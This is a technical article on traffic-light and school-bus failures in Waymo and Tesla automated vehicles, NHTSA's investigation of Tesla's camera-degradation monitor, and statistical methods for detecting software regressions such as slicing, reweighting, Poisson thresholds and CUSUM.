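The recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car-enthusiast site's summary of the filing, says that the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report, also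 reports that the car had followed the officer's directions before losing sight of the officer.

The car had therefore recognised the order correctly, and its error came after a truck blocked its view. An officer's order to stop remains in force until the officer gives another one, however long the view is blocked. A traffic light may change while it is hidden, so an old reading of green soon becomes unreliable. ATLAS, the Karlsruhe system, ignores a reading after three seconds and stops the car if the light's state is unknown. A similar rule would have kept the Waymo car waiting if its software still registered that an officer was directing traffic at the junction.

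Some of the Teslas that stopped and then set off on red may have a comparable fault, in which the software loses track of a light and stops obeying it. The published documents neither support this possibility nor rule it out. A test of single images would not reveal such a fault, so engineers would have to test longer sequences in which something hides the light while the car waits.

AutoSpies reports that Waymo began installing the correction in mid-September, about four months after the crash. The Straits Times reports that Waymo finished on 6 November. The fleet therefore drove with the fault for months after the crash revealed it.

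People directing traffic also complicate any count of red-light violations. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, raises the case of a person who waves a car through a red light but may not be a police officer. If the person is an officer, the car is right to drive through, but a program that compares only the car's path with the signal state will record a violation. If the person is not an officer, the car should stay where it is.

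### A school-bus fix and the incidents that followed

The most complete public record of a fault, its fix and the results concerns how Waymo's cars respond to school buses. In the US, drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends a stop arm. Reading these lights is a different task from reading traffic lights because bus lights flash, they are on a vehicle that moves, and no map shows where they will be. The case is therefore not evidence of how well Waymo's cars read traffic lights, but it shows how a software update can make a fleet perform worse and how hard it is to verify a fix.

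Waymo gave its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form companies use to explain a recall. Waymo's software is designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicts other road users' intentions. After the change, when a car had stopped or was stopping for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on. By this account, the software read the bus's lights correctly but wrongly decided to proceed.

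This is a regression in the sense used throughout, because the company says the behaviour appeared only with the new release. The dates in the recall report show how long it lasted:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the software release |
| Mid-September | Broad deployment across the fleet |
| 22 September | First known event, which field monitoring picked up |
| October | Engineers examine a rise in the rate of events and find the cause |
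| 30 October | A safety committee decides on a correction outside the normal release cycle |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the correction in all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo submits the recall report for 3,067 vehicles |

Almost a month passed between the software's release and its broad deployment, and Waymo knows of no events in that time. A small group of cars may have met too few school buses for one to occur. Engineers noticed the degradation because they were watching a rate and saw it rise. But cars still drove on public roads with the faulty software for about two months after the broad deployment.

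The August release may not explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six incidents in Atlanta since May. If the first was in May, it happened three months before the release that Waymo blames, so the cars may also have had an older weakness.

In December, Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) also reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of these may have involved cars still without the update, which was not fully installed until 17 November.

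There is no such doubt about the incidents in January 2026. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is investigating one on 12 January and another two days later. According to Education Week (2026), the Austin district had by then documented 23 violations with video cameras on its buses. The cameras were an independent check because they recorded passing cars whether or not Waymo's software had detected a problem.

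At least one later incident had a different cause. HeadTopics describes a Waymo car that stopped behind a school bus in January, then drove on after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present. The software fix might not have prevented this even if it worked as intended. Engineers who test a fix only against the original fault will not find other causes of the same violation.

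In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no police tickets since March 2026.

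Most incidents came after the remedy, so the problem did not end, but the rate may still have fallen. Suppose 60 per cent came afterwards and the rest happened in the nine weeks between the broad deployment and the end of the installation. The query opened about 51 weeks after the installation ended. If the later incidents were spread over all 51 weeks, the weekly rate fell by almost three-quarters. If they all happened before March, a period of about 15 weeks, the rate during that period was only 10 per cent lower than before. The dates of the incidents therefore matter more than the share that came after the remedy, as do school holidays and the size of the fleet.

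Waymo's statement about citations is also weaker evidence than a count of violations, because a car receives a citation only if somebody records the event and the police act on it. The company's first known event, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

For a traffic-light fix, the nearest equivalent of the cameras on the buses would be the red-light cameras that some cities use. They do not depend on the car's detector, but they cover only certain junctions, and a photograph of a Tesla does not show whether the driver or FSD was in control.

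### From cases to a rate

These cases show that automated vehicles run red lights and that the failures can recur at the same place. They don't show how often this happens, because an incident is recorded only if somebody notices and reports it. A bystander with a dash camera happened to be behind the Dallas car. A Tesla driver who brakes in time may not think the event is worth a complaint.

The 18 complaints about red lights would represent 180 incidents if one in ten affected drivers complains to NHTSA, or 18,000 if one in a thousand does. The published documents provide no evidence for one rate over the other.

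Calculating a rate also requires a count of the opportunities for a violation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that Waymo's cars drove about 2 million miles a week in late 2025. The company linked 12 citations over 50 days to the school-bus fault, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. Most of those miles were driven with no stopped school bus in sight, so the per-mile figure doesn't show how often the cars were cited when they met one. The rate would be one citation per thousand encounters if the cars met 12,000 stopped buses in that time, or one per hundred if they met 1,200. For red lights, the matching count would be the number of times the cars approached a signal that was red.

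To show a decline, an investigator would need that rate for two periods, with incidents found the same way in both. Waymo's engineers had something close to this for school buses, which is how they noticed the rise in October 2025. No public record of a red-light case includes such a comparison. For Tesla, the monthly mileage and dated incidents that NHTSA requested could allow a rough first estimate, if the agency publishes them.

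## Defect investigation: a warning system that missed poor camera visibility

The red-light investigation leaves open whether Tesla's software misread the lights. NHTSA's other investigation of FSD concerns a safeguard against misreadings. The software, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, should detect when the cameras are impaired and warn the driver. It is a runtime monitor in customers' cars and appears to have the most detailed public record of any deployed monitor whose performance has been questioned.

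The published files describe crashes with a pedestrian and with vehicles ahead, but none involving a traffic light. The case is still relevant to traffic lights. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains that FSD relies on cameras alone, and FSD plans its path from traffic signals as well as vehicles and pedestrians. Glare that hides a car can also hide a signal. It may hide signals more or less often than cars, because a lamp is much smaller than a car but produces its own light.

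In this investigation, "degradation" means that sun, fog or dust is currently impairing the cameras, perhaps for only a few seconds. It does not mean a slow decline over months, although a good monitor should help with both.

### From a fatal crash to an engineering analysis

In mid-2021 Tesla began switching its cars from a combination of cameras and radar to cameras alone. It developed the degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla reported the crash on 27 June 2024 under the Standing General Order, a federal order that requires companies to report certain crashes. The next day it began developing an update to the detection system. The published documents contain no explanation for the seven months between the crash and the report, and the dates alone don't prove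 that the report prompted the update.

NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. It then had four reports of crashes involving sun glare, fog or airborne dust, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The alleged defect was that the system's controls failed to react appropriately to poor visibility. By March 2026 the agency had nine crashes and a narrower allegation, that the monitor fails to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately. A car that warned its driver in good time but drove on too fast into fog would clearly fit the first allegation but not the second.

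On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. It covers an estimated 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million, and now includes the 2025 and 2026 models, so the increase doesn't mean that more cars have failed. The document that opened this stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), raises concerns about the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated" and adds six recent incidents for analysis. NHTSA also states that it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. The document does not identify the crashes that prompted its concern about the updated version.

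### No warning, or one too late to use

NHTSA alleges that in some crashes the monitor did not detect that common conditions such as glare had impaired the cameras, and that in others the driver got no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In any of these crashes where the monitor also gave no warning, it and the detector failed together, which can happen when they share a camera.

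A warning is useful only if enough time remains for everything that has to follow it. Let D be the distance to the hazard when the glare begins. The driver can avoid the collision by braking only if:

v × (detection time + alert time + driver's response time) + v² / (2a) ≤ D

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary vehicle, the driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, and the brakes slow the car at 7 m/s². The car travels 42 metres before the driver brakes and another 55 metres before it stops, so the alert must come at least 97 metres from the vehicle, or 3.5 seconds before the car would reach it. If the alert comes only 2.5 seconds before, the car hits the vehicle at about 70 km/h. If it comes 1.5 seconds before or less, the driver has no time to brake at all. In both cases, a log would still record that the monitor had detected the problem and warned the driver.

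When the car approaches a red light at 50 km/h, the same driver needs the alert 35 metres before the stop line. If the car turns into low sun 60 metres before the line, the monitor has 1.8 seconds to detect the glare and produce the alert. Designers may want the monitor to wait for two seconds of bad images so that a brief reflection does not trigger an alert, but here that would make every warning late. If the driver is looking elsewhere and needs 3 seconds to react, the monitor has about 0.3 seconds.

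### Three of the nine crashes

Tesla told NHTSA that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. "Affected" is weaker than "prevented", because an alert that came a second earlier could count even if the driver still had no time to stop. Tesla made this assessment itself, and its method is not public. The figure implies that Tesla did not expect the update to make a difference in the other six crashes.

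Three out of nine does not measure how often the updated monitor works, because the review includes only crashes in which the older protection had already failed. When the monitor warns a driver in time, there is usually no crash to review. Nine is also a small number. Even if these were a random sample of such crashes, the true share that the update might affect could be anywhere from about 7 to 70 per cent. The crashes also provide no information about whether the update made false alarms more or less frequent.

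### Crashes that the data may have missed

There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla said limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting over parts of the period. In the agency's document, Tesla describes only the data limits and NHTSA draws the conclusion about under-reporting, though Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* attributes the admission of possible under-reporting to Tesla.

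To find a relevant crash in its records, a company has to establish that a collision happened, that FSD was engaged and that visibility was poor. The published documents don't show which of these facts was missing or unreliably labeled. Visibility is the hardest to label automatically. A search that relies on the monitor's own alerts will miss the crashes in which the monitor detected nothing, so somebody has to check the video or the weather to find them.

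NHTSA changed its definition of a relevant crash in a way that helps with this. *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) included crashes in which the car had detected poor visibility or a consumer alleged it. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) adds crashes in which somebody identified poor visibility in an assessment afterward. It also requires FSD to have been engaged at some point in the 15 seconds before the crash, rather than the 30 seconds before. Counts from the two letters are therefore not directly comparable, since a crash 20 seconds after the driver switched FSD off would have counted only under the first.

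Uneven labelling also makes trends hard to detect. Suppose 20 such crashes happen every year, and the labels identify five of them in the first year and 15 in the second. The recorded number triples although the cars are no worse. If labelling deteriorated, it could hide a real increase. The monthly mileage that NHTSA requested won't correct for this, and it covers all driving, broken down by mode and model, not just the miles driven in glare, fog or dust.

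### The letter of 2 July 2026

The 2026 letter contains 24 numbered requests. For each version of FSD's detection strategy since 2020, Tesla has to describe the poor-visibility conditions that the system recognises and those it cannot recognise. NHTSA also asks for the time between successive events, which would show where in the sequence a warning is lost:

| Interval | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
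| Fog, dust or glare comes into view → system recognises it | A long interval: detection is slow |
| Recognition → decision to stay engaged or disengage | A long interval: FSD keeps driving on poor images |
| First detection → alert to the driver | A long interval: the driver learns of the problem late |
| Alert → disengagement | A short interval: the driver has to take over before being ready |
| Last alert → crash | A short interval: the warning may have come too late |

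For each crash, NHTSA requests the time between the last alert and the collision, but this figure can be misleading. If a car warned its driver 20 seconds before a collision and again half a second before it, the figure would be half a second, even though the driver had an earlier chance to respond. A crash with no alert has no such figure, so an average of the available figures would leave out the worst cases. NHTSA also requests the number and types of alerts, the vehicle logs and the video, from which an investigator could reconstruct the sequence of events.

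The letter asks for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. These figures would show when a warning is necessary. Even with no delay, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 55 metres to stop from 100 km/h and 5 metres from 30 km/h. A detection range of 40 metres would therefore be adequate at 30 km/h but dangerous at 100 km/h, so the monitor's alarm threshold should depend on speed.

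The request does not specify the object to be detected. A car 1.8 metres wide spans six times as many pixels horizontally as a 30-centimetre lamp at the same distance, and detecting a signal housing is easier than identifying the colour of its light. A detection range for vehicles would therefore be of little use for judging performance on red lights. A developer would have to measure the same distances separately for each signal state.

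According to NHTSA, Tesla often uses "regressions" as a metric in its internal documents on performance relevant to the monitor. The agency asks for the current definition of the term, any earlier definitions, and comparisons between software versions. It also asks for tests in poor visibility from before and after Tesla switched to cameras alone.

The definition matters because Tesla could reduce the number of regressions by changing what counts as one. If it stopped counting late warnings, for example, the number would fall even though drivers got no more time to react. If "regression" has its usual meaning of getting worse from one version to the next, the metric also leaves out constant weaknesses, such as a monitor missing the same 100 glare scenes in every version. Comparing each version with the correct answer, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal those misses.

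NHTSA also requests everything connected with a Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency says it appears particularly relevant to changes in the monitor and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public, and its title is weak evidence of what it concludes. Radar cannot detect a traffic light's colour, so restoring it would not directly help with a red light in glare. But it can detect a vehicle that the camera has lost, and such a disagreement between the two sensors would be evidence that the camera is impaired.

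**Errors and thresholds.** For two versions of the monitoring software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", NHTSA asks for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences, and for the alarm threshold. It also asks how many training and test images show fog, glare or dust. NHTSA does not say in the letter whether either version is the update that Tesla began in June 2024.

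A separate request covers changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, including any resulting increase in misses. A single accuracy figure can hide this trade-off. Suppose the cameras are impaired for 1,000 of a million minutes of driving, and an engineer raises the alarm threshold:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired minutes detected | 700 | 500 |
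| Impaired minutes missed | 300 | 500 |
| False alarms | 2,000 | 500 |
| Minutes classified correctly | 99.77% | 99.90% |

Accuracy rises and drivers get far fewer needless warnings, but the monitor misses two-thirds more dangerous minutes. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the car does after an alarm and how drivers respond to false alarms.

In 2024 an update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks Tesla for the reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. Testing the monitor alone could not reveal this effect, because the software could detect glare as well as before while drivers notice the alert later. There may be a good argument for the change, since people can learn to ignore frequent chimes. NHTSA's letter does not include Tesla's reason.

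### Supervision and "direct photon-counting"

Tesla describes FSD (Supervised) as a level 2 system in its correspondence with NHTSA and states in a website footnote that it requires active supervision. This is a serious argument about responsibility, because the driver faces the same sun or fog as the cameras and can slow down without waiting for an alert.

But the driver does not see the camera's image. A sun visor shades only the driver's eyes, and haze on the camera's lens may be invisible from the seat. A driver who sees a red light clearly still cannot tell from that whether FSD has detected it. The monitor is supposed to supply this information, and a timely alert is more important because the driver has a duty to supervise. NHTSA writes that in the nine crashes the drivers may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

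The agency also asks Tesla whether 15 public statements are accurate and whether each implies more automation than the system has. Tesla claimed in one post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, claimed in another that FSD "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA has published no conclusion about how such statements affected the drivers who crashed.

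A driverless car has no driver to warn about poor visibility, so its software has to slow or stop the car. In May 2025 NHTSA asked Tesla how its planned robotaxis in Austin, Texas, would react to poor visibility, as Sowetan's *US agency asks Tesla to answer questions on Texas robotaxi plan* (2025) reports.

Tesla's technical answer is what it calls direct photon-counting. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company said this method eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. There are no public test results for the claim. If the name refers to using the sensor's raw measurements instead of a processed image, the method could preserve detail that ordinary processing discards. It could not recover detail from a pixel that had already reached its maximum value, or light that fog or dust had blocked before it reached the camera. Even a complete fix for glare would therefore leave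 part of the alleged defect unresolved.

NHTSA asks which cars and software versions have the feature, how much it reduces glare, and whether it would have improved detection in each crash. It also asks whether Tesla adjusted the monitor's thresholds because of the feature. Better images change what the detector can handle, so an alarm threshold that suited the old images may be wrong for the new ones.

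### Tesla's response and the current status

Tesla has responded to NHTSA several times, but the public can read almost none of what it submitted. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) argues that publishing the marked material would help competitors improve their own technology and investigations, and asks NHTSA to keep it confidential permanently. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) seeks similar treatment for a presentation on direct photon-counting that the company gave in July 2025. Another response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). When Land Line examined the investigation's page, nearly all of the 55 documents on it were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

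The answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on regressions, photon-counting, the individual crashes and the trade-offs in reducing false alarms (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Answers about the detection intervals, the ranges in fog and glare, and the monitor's error counts were still due in August. Neither set of answers appears to be public.

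An engineering analysis indicates that NHTSA considers a concern serious enough for closer study, but it is not a finding of defect. It is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall, as Electrek (2026) explains. On the day it sent the July letter, NHTSA closed a 2022 evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

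EA26002 still appears to be open, with no recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes the investigation as continuing. The article was written after a Tesla struck a parked patrol car in California on 13 October 2026. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part.

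## Statistics: how an average stays steady while a detector gets worse

NHTSA has asked Tesla how often its monitor was right and wrong. Even complete and accurate counts can hide a decline if they combine all driving in one figure. The following example is invented, but the arithmetic applies to any fleet.

A fleet makes one million signal approaches a day, and 1 per cent of them face low sun. A miss is an approach on which the detector fails to read the light in time for a comfortable stop. After a software update, the detector misses five times as often in low sun and somewhat less often everywhere else.

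| | Approaches a day | Miss rate before | Misses before | Miss rate after | Misses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 10,000 | 0.100% | 10 | 0.500% | 50 |
| Elsewhere | 990,000 | 0.010% | 99 | 0.006% | 59 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 0.011% | 109 | 0.011% | 109 |

An engineer who watches only the total would conclude that the update changed nothing. The total is a weighted average:

overall miss rate = sum over slices of (share of approaches × miss rate in the slice)

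Low sun has a weight of only 0.01, so a rise of 0.4 percentage points in its rate adds 0.004 points to the overall rate. A fall of 0.004 points elsewhere cancels it.

A smaller slice can get worse unnoticed even if nothing else improves. If only one approach in a thousand faced low sun, misses in low sun would rise from 1 to 5 a day, and the daily total would rise from about 101 to 105. Chance alone moves a daily count of that size by about 10 in either direction.

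The danger can also grow while the number of misses stays the same. Low sun dazzles the driver and the car's other cameras too, so 50 misses in low sun are probably more dangerous than 50 in clear conditions.

### The same effect in measured data

Much of the research on hidden losses comes from medicine. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. A drain is the usual treatment, so the model did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. About 80 per cent of the collapsed-lung cases in the test images had a drain, so the average mostly reflected these easier cases.

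Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, studied how models lose accuracy when they are moved to a new setting. A model that predicts which patients will return to hospital lost 6.1 per cent in accuracy at a second hospital, but 15.4 per cent in a subgroup that made up 41.8 per cent of the patients there. If the mix of patients was similar at both hospitals, the model lost almost no accuracy on the other patients. The two hospitals had extracted the number of emergency visits differently, and correcting this reduced the loss.

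In another test, Singh and colleagues retrained a model that predicts health-insurance coverage. Retraining it for everyone raised the overall AUROC from 0.692 to 0.730 but left one subgroup at 0.418, with a wide margin of error. An update aimed only at the people for whom the original model performed poorly reached 0.748 overall and 0.664 in that subgroup.

*VLADriveBench* (2026) provides the closest example for traffic lights. It tests driving models that describe the scene in words before choosing a path, including two versions of a model called Alpamayo in simulated driving. The table shows how often each version named the light's colour correctly when it mentioned the light.

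| Light and distance | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Red, far | 99.6% | 82.6% |
| Red, medium | 97.8% | 84.1% |
| Red, near | 72.1% | 87.3% |
| Green, far | 86.1% | 92.5% |
| Green, medium | 40.9% | 92.3% |
| Green, near | 93.8% | 95.6% |
| Plain average of the six | 81.7% | 89.1% |

The newer version is better on average and more consistent, but its error rate on distant red lights rose from 0.4 to 17.4 per cent. These figures exclude lights the model failed to detect, and they don't measure how often the car would have run a red light.

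### Growth into easier roads

An overall rate can also fall while every slice gets worse, if the fleet does more of its driving where errors are rare. Suppose an operator expands from a city centre into the suburbs, and the miss rate rises by half in both places:

| | Approaches before | Miss rate before | Approaches after | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | 400,000 | 0.020% | 400,000 | 0.030% |
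| Suburbs | 100,000 | 0.004% | 1,100,000 | 0.006% |
| All | 500,000 | 0.017% | 1,500,000 | 0.012% |

The overall rate falls by about a quarter because most approaches are now in the suburbs. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Expansion can also make a steady system look worse. In *Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024), Chen, Scanlon and colleagues traced how their employer, Waymo, spread through San Francisco. Its first 100,000 miles without a human driver were mainly in the Sunset district, where people crash less often than elsewhere in the city. Later it drove more in the north-east, where people crash more often. If human drivers had driven where Waymo's cars did, their rate of police-reported crashes would have been 8.08 per million miles instead of 5.86.

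The average can also stay nearly steady when risk rises only at night. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), people drive only 1.5 per cent of their miles between midnight and 4 a.m., when their crash rate is two to six times the average. If the rate were four times the average, those hours would account for 6 per cent of crashes, so doubling the risk during them would raise the total by only 6 per cent.

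The low-sun slice changes size with the seasons. If its share doubled from 1 to 2 per cent in winter, the number of misses in it would double without any change in the detector. An engineer should therefore compare miss rates within the slice, preferably for the same month in different years.

### Events that never enter the count

A recorded count depends on how many failures happen and how many of them somebody records:

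recorded events = failures × share recorded

Suppose a detector's failures double from 100 to 200 a month, but safety drivers become more watchful and miss only 5 per cent of them instead of 10 per cent. The cars still run 10 red lights a month.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) estimated how many collisions such takeovers prevented. The data cover 6.1 million miles with trained drivers around Phoenix, plus 65,000 miles without them. After each takeover, a simulation continued the drive with the software in control. If the car's path overlapped with another road user's, a second model estimated how that person would have reacted. This added 29 simulated contacts to the 18 that happened, so counting only the actual contacts would have missed 62 per cent of the total.

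The simulated contacts depend on assumptions about how people react. The method also counts only contacts, so it would leave out a takeover that stopped the car from running a red light at an empty junction. For traffic lights, the simulation should check whether the car would have crossed the line on red, regardless of other traffic.

Labels can go missing in a similar way if people label only the clips that triggers select. An update that makes the detector more confident in its wrong answers can then reduce the number of clips selected and make the detector seem better. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that the new errors an update causes can involve high-confidence cases, not only ambiguous images. Labelling a random sample of approaches avoids this problem, at the labelling cost described earlier.

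### Too many easy frames

A car captures most of its frames of a traffic light when the light is easiest to read. In *VLADriveBench*'s example, a car processes ten frames a second, so a ten-second stop at a red light adds 100 frames to the score, while two seconds of cruising add only 20.

Longer queues can hide a loss of detection range. Suppose a car approaches a red light at 50 km/h, brakes at 3 m/s² and waits 30 seconds at the line. It first reads the light from 80 metres away. Between the 120-metre mark and the end of the wait, it reads the light correctly in 93.0 per cent of frames. Months later the detection range has halved to 40 metres, but traffic is heavier and the car waits 75 seconds. The share of correct frames is now 93.3 per cent, although the detection range exceeds the car's 32-metre braking distance by only 8 metres, down from 48.

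*VLADriveBench* corrects for this by dividing the route into one-metre sections, calculating a score for each and averaging the scores. The whole wait then counts as a single metre. In the example, the score falls from about 67 per cent to 33 per cent, in line with the loss of range. The correction is easy to apply because it requires only the car's position for each frame.

### Several software versions in one figure

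If 5 per cent of a fleet runs a new version that fails three times as often as the old one, the fleet's failure rate rises by only 10 per cent. The average since launch changes even more slowly. If the fleet drives the same amount each month and its failure rate doubles in the 24th month, that average rises by about 4 per cent.

Separating the software versions solves this but leaves fewer events for each. Running old events through the newest software is not a fair substitute, because engineers had improved it with lessons from those same events. Schwall and colleagues therefore used the version each car was running at the time.

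### How many events a comparison needs

Even with the right slice and a single software version, rare events take a long time to accumulate. Suppose an engineer expects 10 crashes over some distance. If crashes are independent, their count follows a Poisson distribution, and there is about a 5 per cent chance of 16 or more even if nothing has changed. If the true rate has doubled, so that the expected count is 20, the chance of 16 or more is 84 per cent. An alarm set at 16 crashes would therefore miss about one doubling in six.

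The table gives the distances for a baseline of one crash per million miles.

| Expected crashes | Miles needed | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 million | 7 | 3% | 39% |
| 5 | 5 million | 10 | 3% | 54% |
| 10 | 10 million | 16 | 5% | 84% |
| 20 | 20 million | 29 | 3% | 97% |

A test fleet of 100 cars that each drive 150 miles a day would need almost two years to cover ten million miles. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would need five weeks, but only if every car ran the same version, and the developer may have replaced that version by then. For a slice with 1 per cent of the miles and the same crash rate, the large fleet would need almost ten years.

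Counting milder incidents shortens the wait. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimates 4.8 to 6.3 reported incidents per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars in four cities, so ten incidents would take roughly two million miles. But a count of every kind of incident is a poor measure of traffic-light detection. If misread lights cause one incident in a hundred, doubling the misreadings raises the total by only 1 per cent. An engineer would need about 70,000 expected incidents to detect that rise with the same reliability as above.

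### What zero events can show

The 3/n limit used earlier for road tests is called the rule of three. If events occur at a rate r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−r × n). Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives r × n = 3.0, and therefore r = 3/n. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the corresponding formula from ISO 21448:

distance without an event = −ln(α) / highest acceptable rate

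Here α is the accepted risk of passing a system whose rate is exactly at the limit. With α at 5 per cent and a limit of one event per million miles, the distance is three million miles.

The developer must fix this distance in advance. A plan that allows one event from the start requires 4.74 million miles. If the developer plans for zero events but extends the test to 4.74 million miles after recording one, the chance that a system exactly at the limit passes rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent.

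A test without events is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. If the rate has risen from one event per 100 million miles to one per two million, a three-million-mile test will still have no events about 22 per cent of the time.

### Fixed reference sets

Since real driving keeps changing, a developer can test each version on the same labelled approaches. Any difference in the results must then come from the software. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) expresses regressions as a negative flip rate:

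negative flip rate = cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong / all cases

In the low-sun example, the total number of misses barely changes, but the negative flip rate in low sun is at least 0.4 per cent.

Like the regression sets described earlier, a fixed set can't reveal changes in the street or the camera. The developer therefore has to pay for fresh labels, and should keep the old set to compare versions.

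### Slices chosen in advance

The most direct remedy in the low-sun example is to report low sun separately. Suppose people can label 2,000 clips a day, which takes about 11 hours at 20 seconds each. If they draw the clips from all driving, they find about one miss every five days, both before and after the update. If they draw only from low sun, they find about two misses a day before the update and ten a day after it. The labelling takes the same time, but leaves none of those hours for other slices.

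Somebody also has to know which slices matter. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find them:

- People list and label the subsets beforehand, which is slow and leaves out any subset they don't think of.
- An expert looks through the model's errors for patterns, but may overlook a rare one.
- A program groups similar images and compares the groups' error rates. In the chest X-rays, it produced a high-error group with drains in 17 per cent of images and a low-error group with drains in 84 per cent. On a set of bone X-rays, it found no useful separation.

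Recorded conditions may not match the real cause of failure, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) argues for medical images. Likewise, a car may log the weather and the time but not the haze on its lens. When such records are missing, *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) groups similar inputs automatically, measures how much the inputs in each group have changed, and reports the largest change. This keeps a stable average from hiding one changed group, but a change in the inputs may not affect accuracy.

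In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose marking each labelled case as right or wrong and testing whether the frequency of each combination of conditions and correctness has changed. Such a test could detect that more errors now occur in low sun even when the total number of errors is constant. It still needs labels, and more of them as more conditions are recorded.

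### Reweighting to a constant mix

When the mix of driving has changed, an engineer can combine the current miss rates using the old shares of driving. In the suburban example, 80 per cent of approaches were originally in the city centre:

reweighted miss rate = 0.8 × 0.030% + 0.2 × 0.006% = 0.0252%

The original rate was 0.0168 per cent, so the calculation recovers the true increase of one half. The same calculation would not help in the low-sun example, where the mix stayed the same and an improvement in one slice hid a decline in another.

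Reweighting corrects only for differences between the chosen slices. As Chen and colleagues point out, broad slices can hide the effect, and other differences may remain within each one. Narrow slices contain few events, and a large weight on one of them magnifies its random variation.

### CUSUM: adding up small excesses

A daily alarm catches a sudden jump but may ignore a small rise that lasts for weeks. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the excess from day to day:

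new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + today's count − normal count − allowance)

The allowance absorbs ordinary variation, and resetting negative sums to zero prevents a good month from hiding a later decline. Suppose people label all 10,000 low-sun approaches each day and normally find 10 misses. With an allowance of 2.5, only daily misses above 12.5 add to the sum. The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds 12.6, which is four standard deviations of the daily count.

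| Day | Misses | Difference from 12.5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | +3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 14 | +1.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 17 | +4.5 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 13 | +0.5 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 18 | +5.5 | 15.5: alarm |

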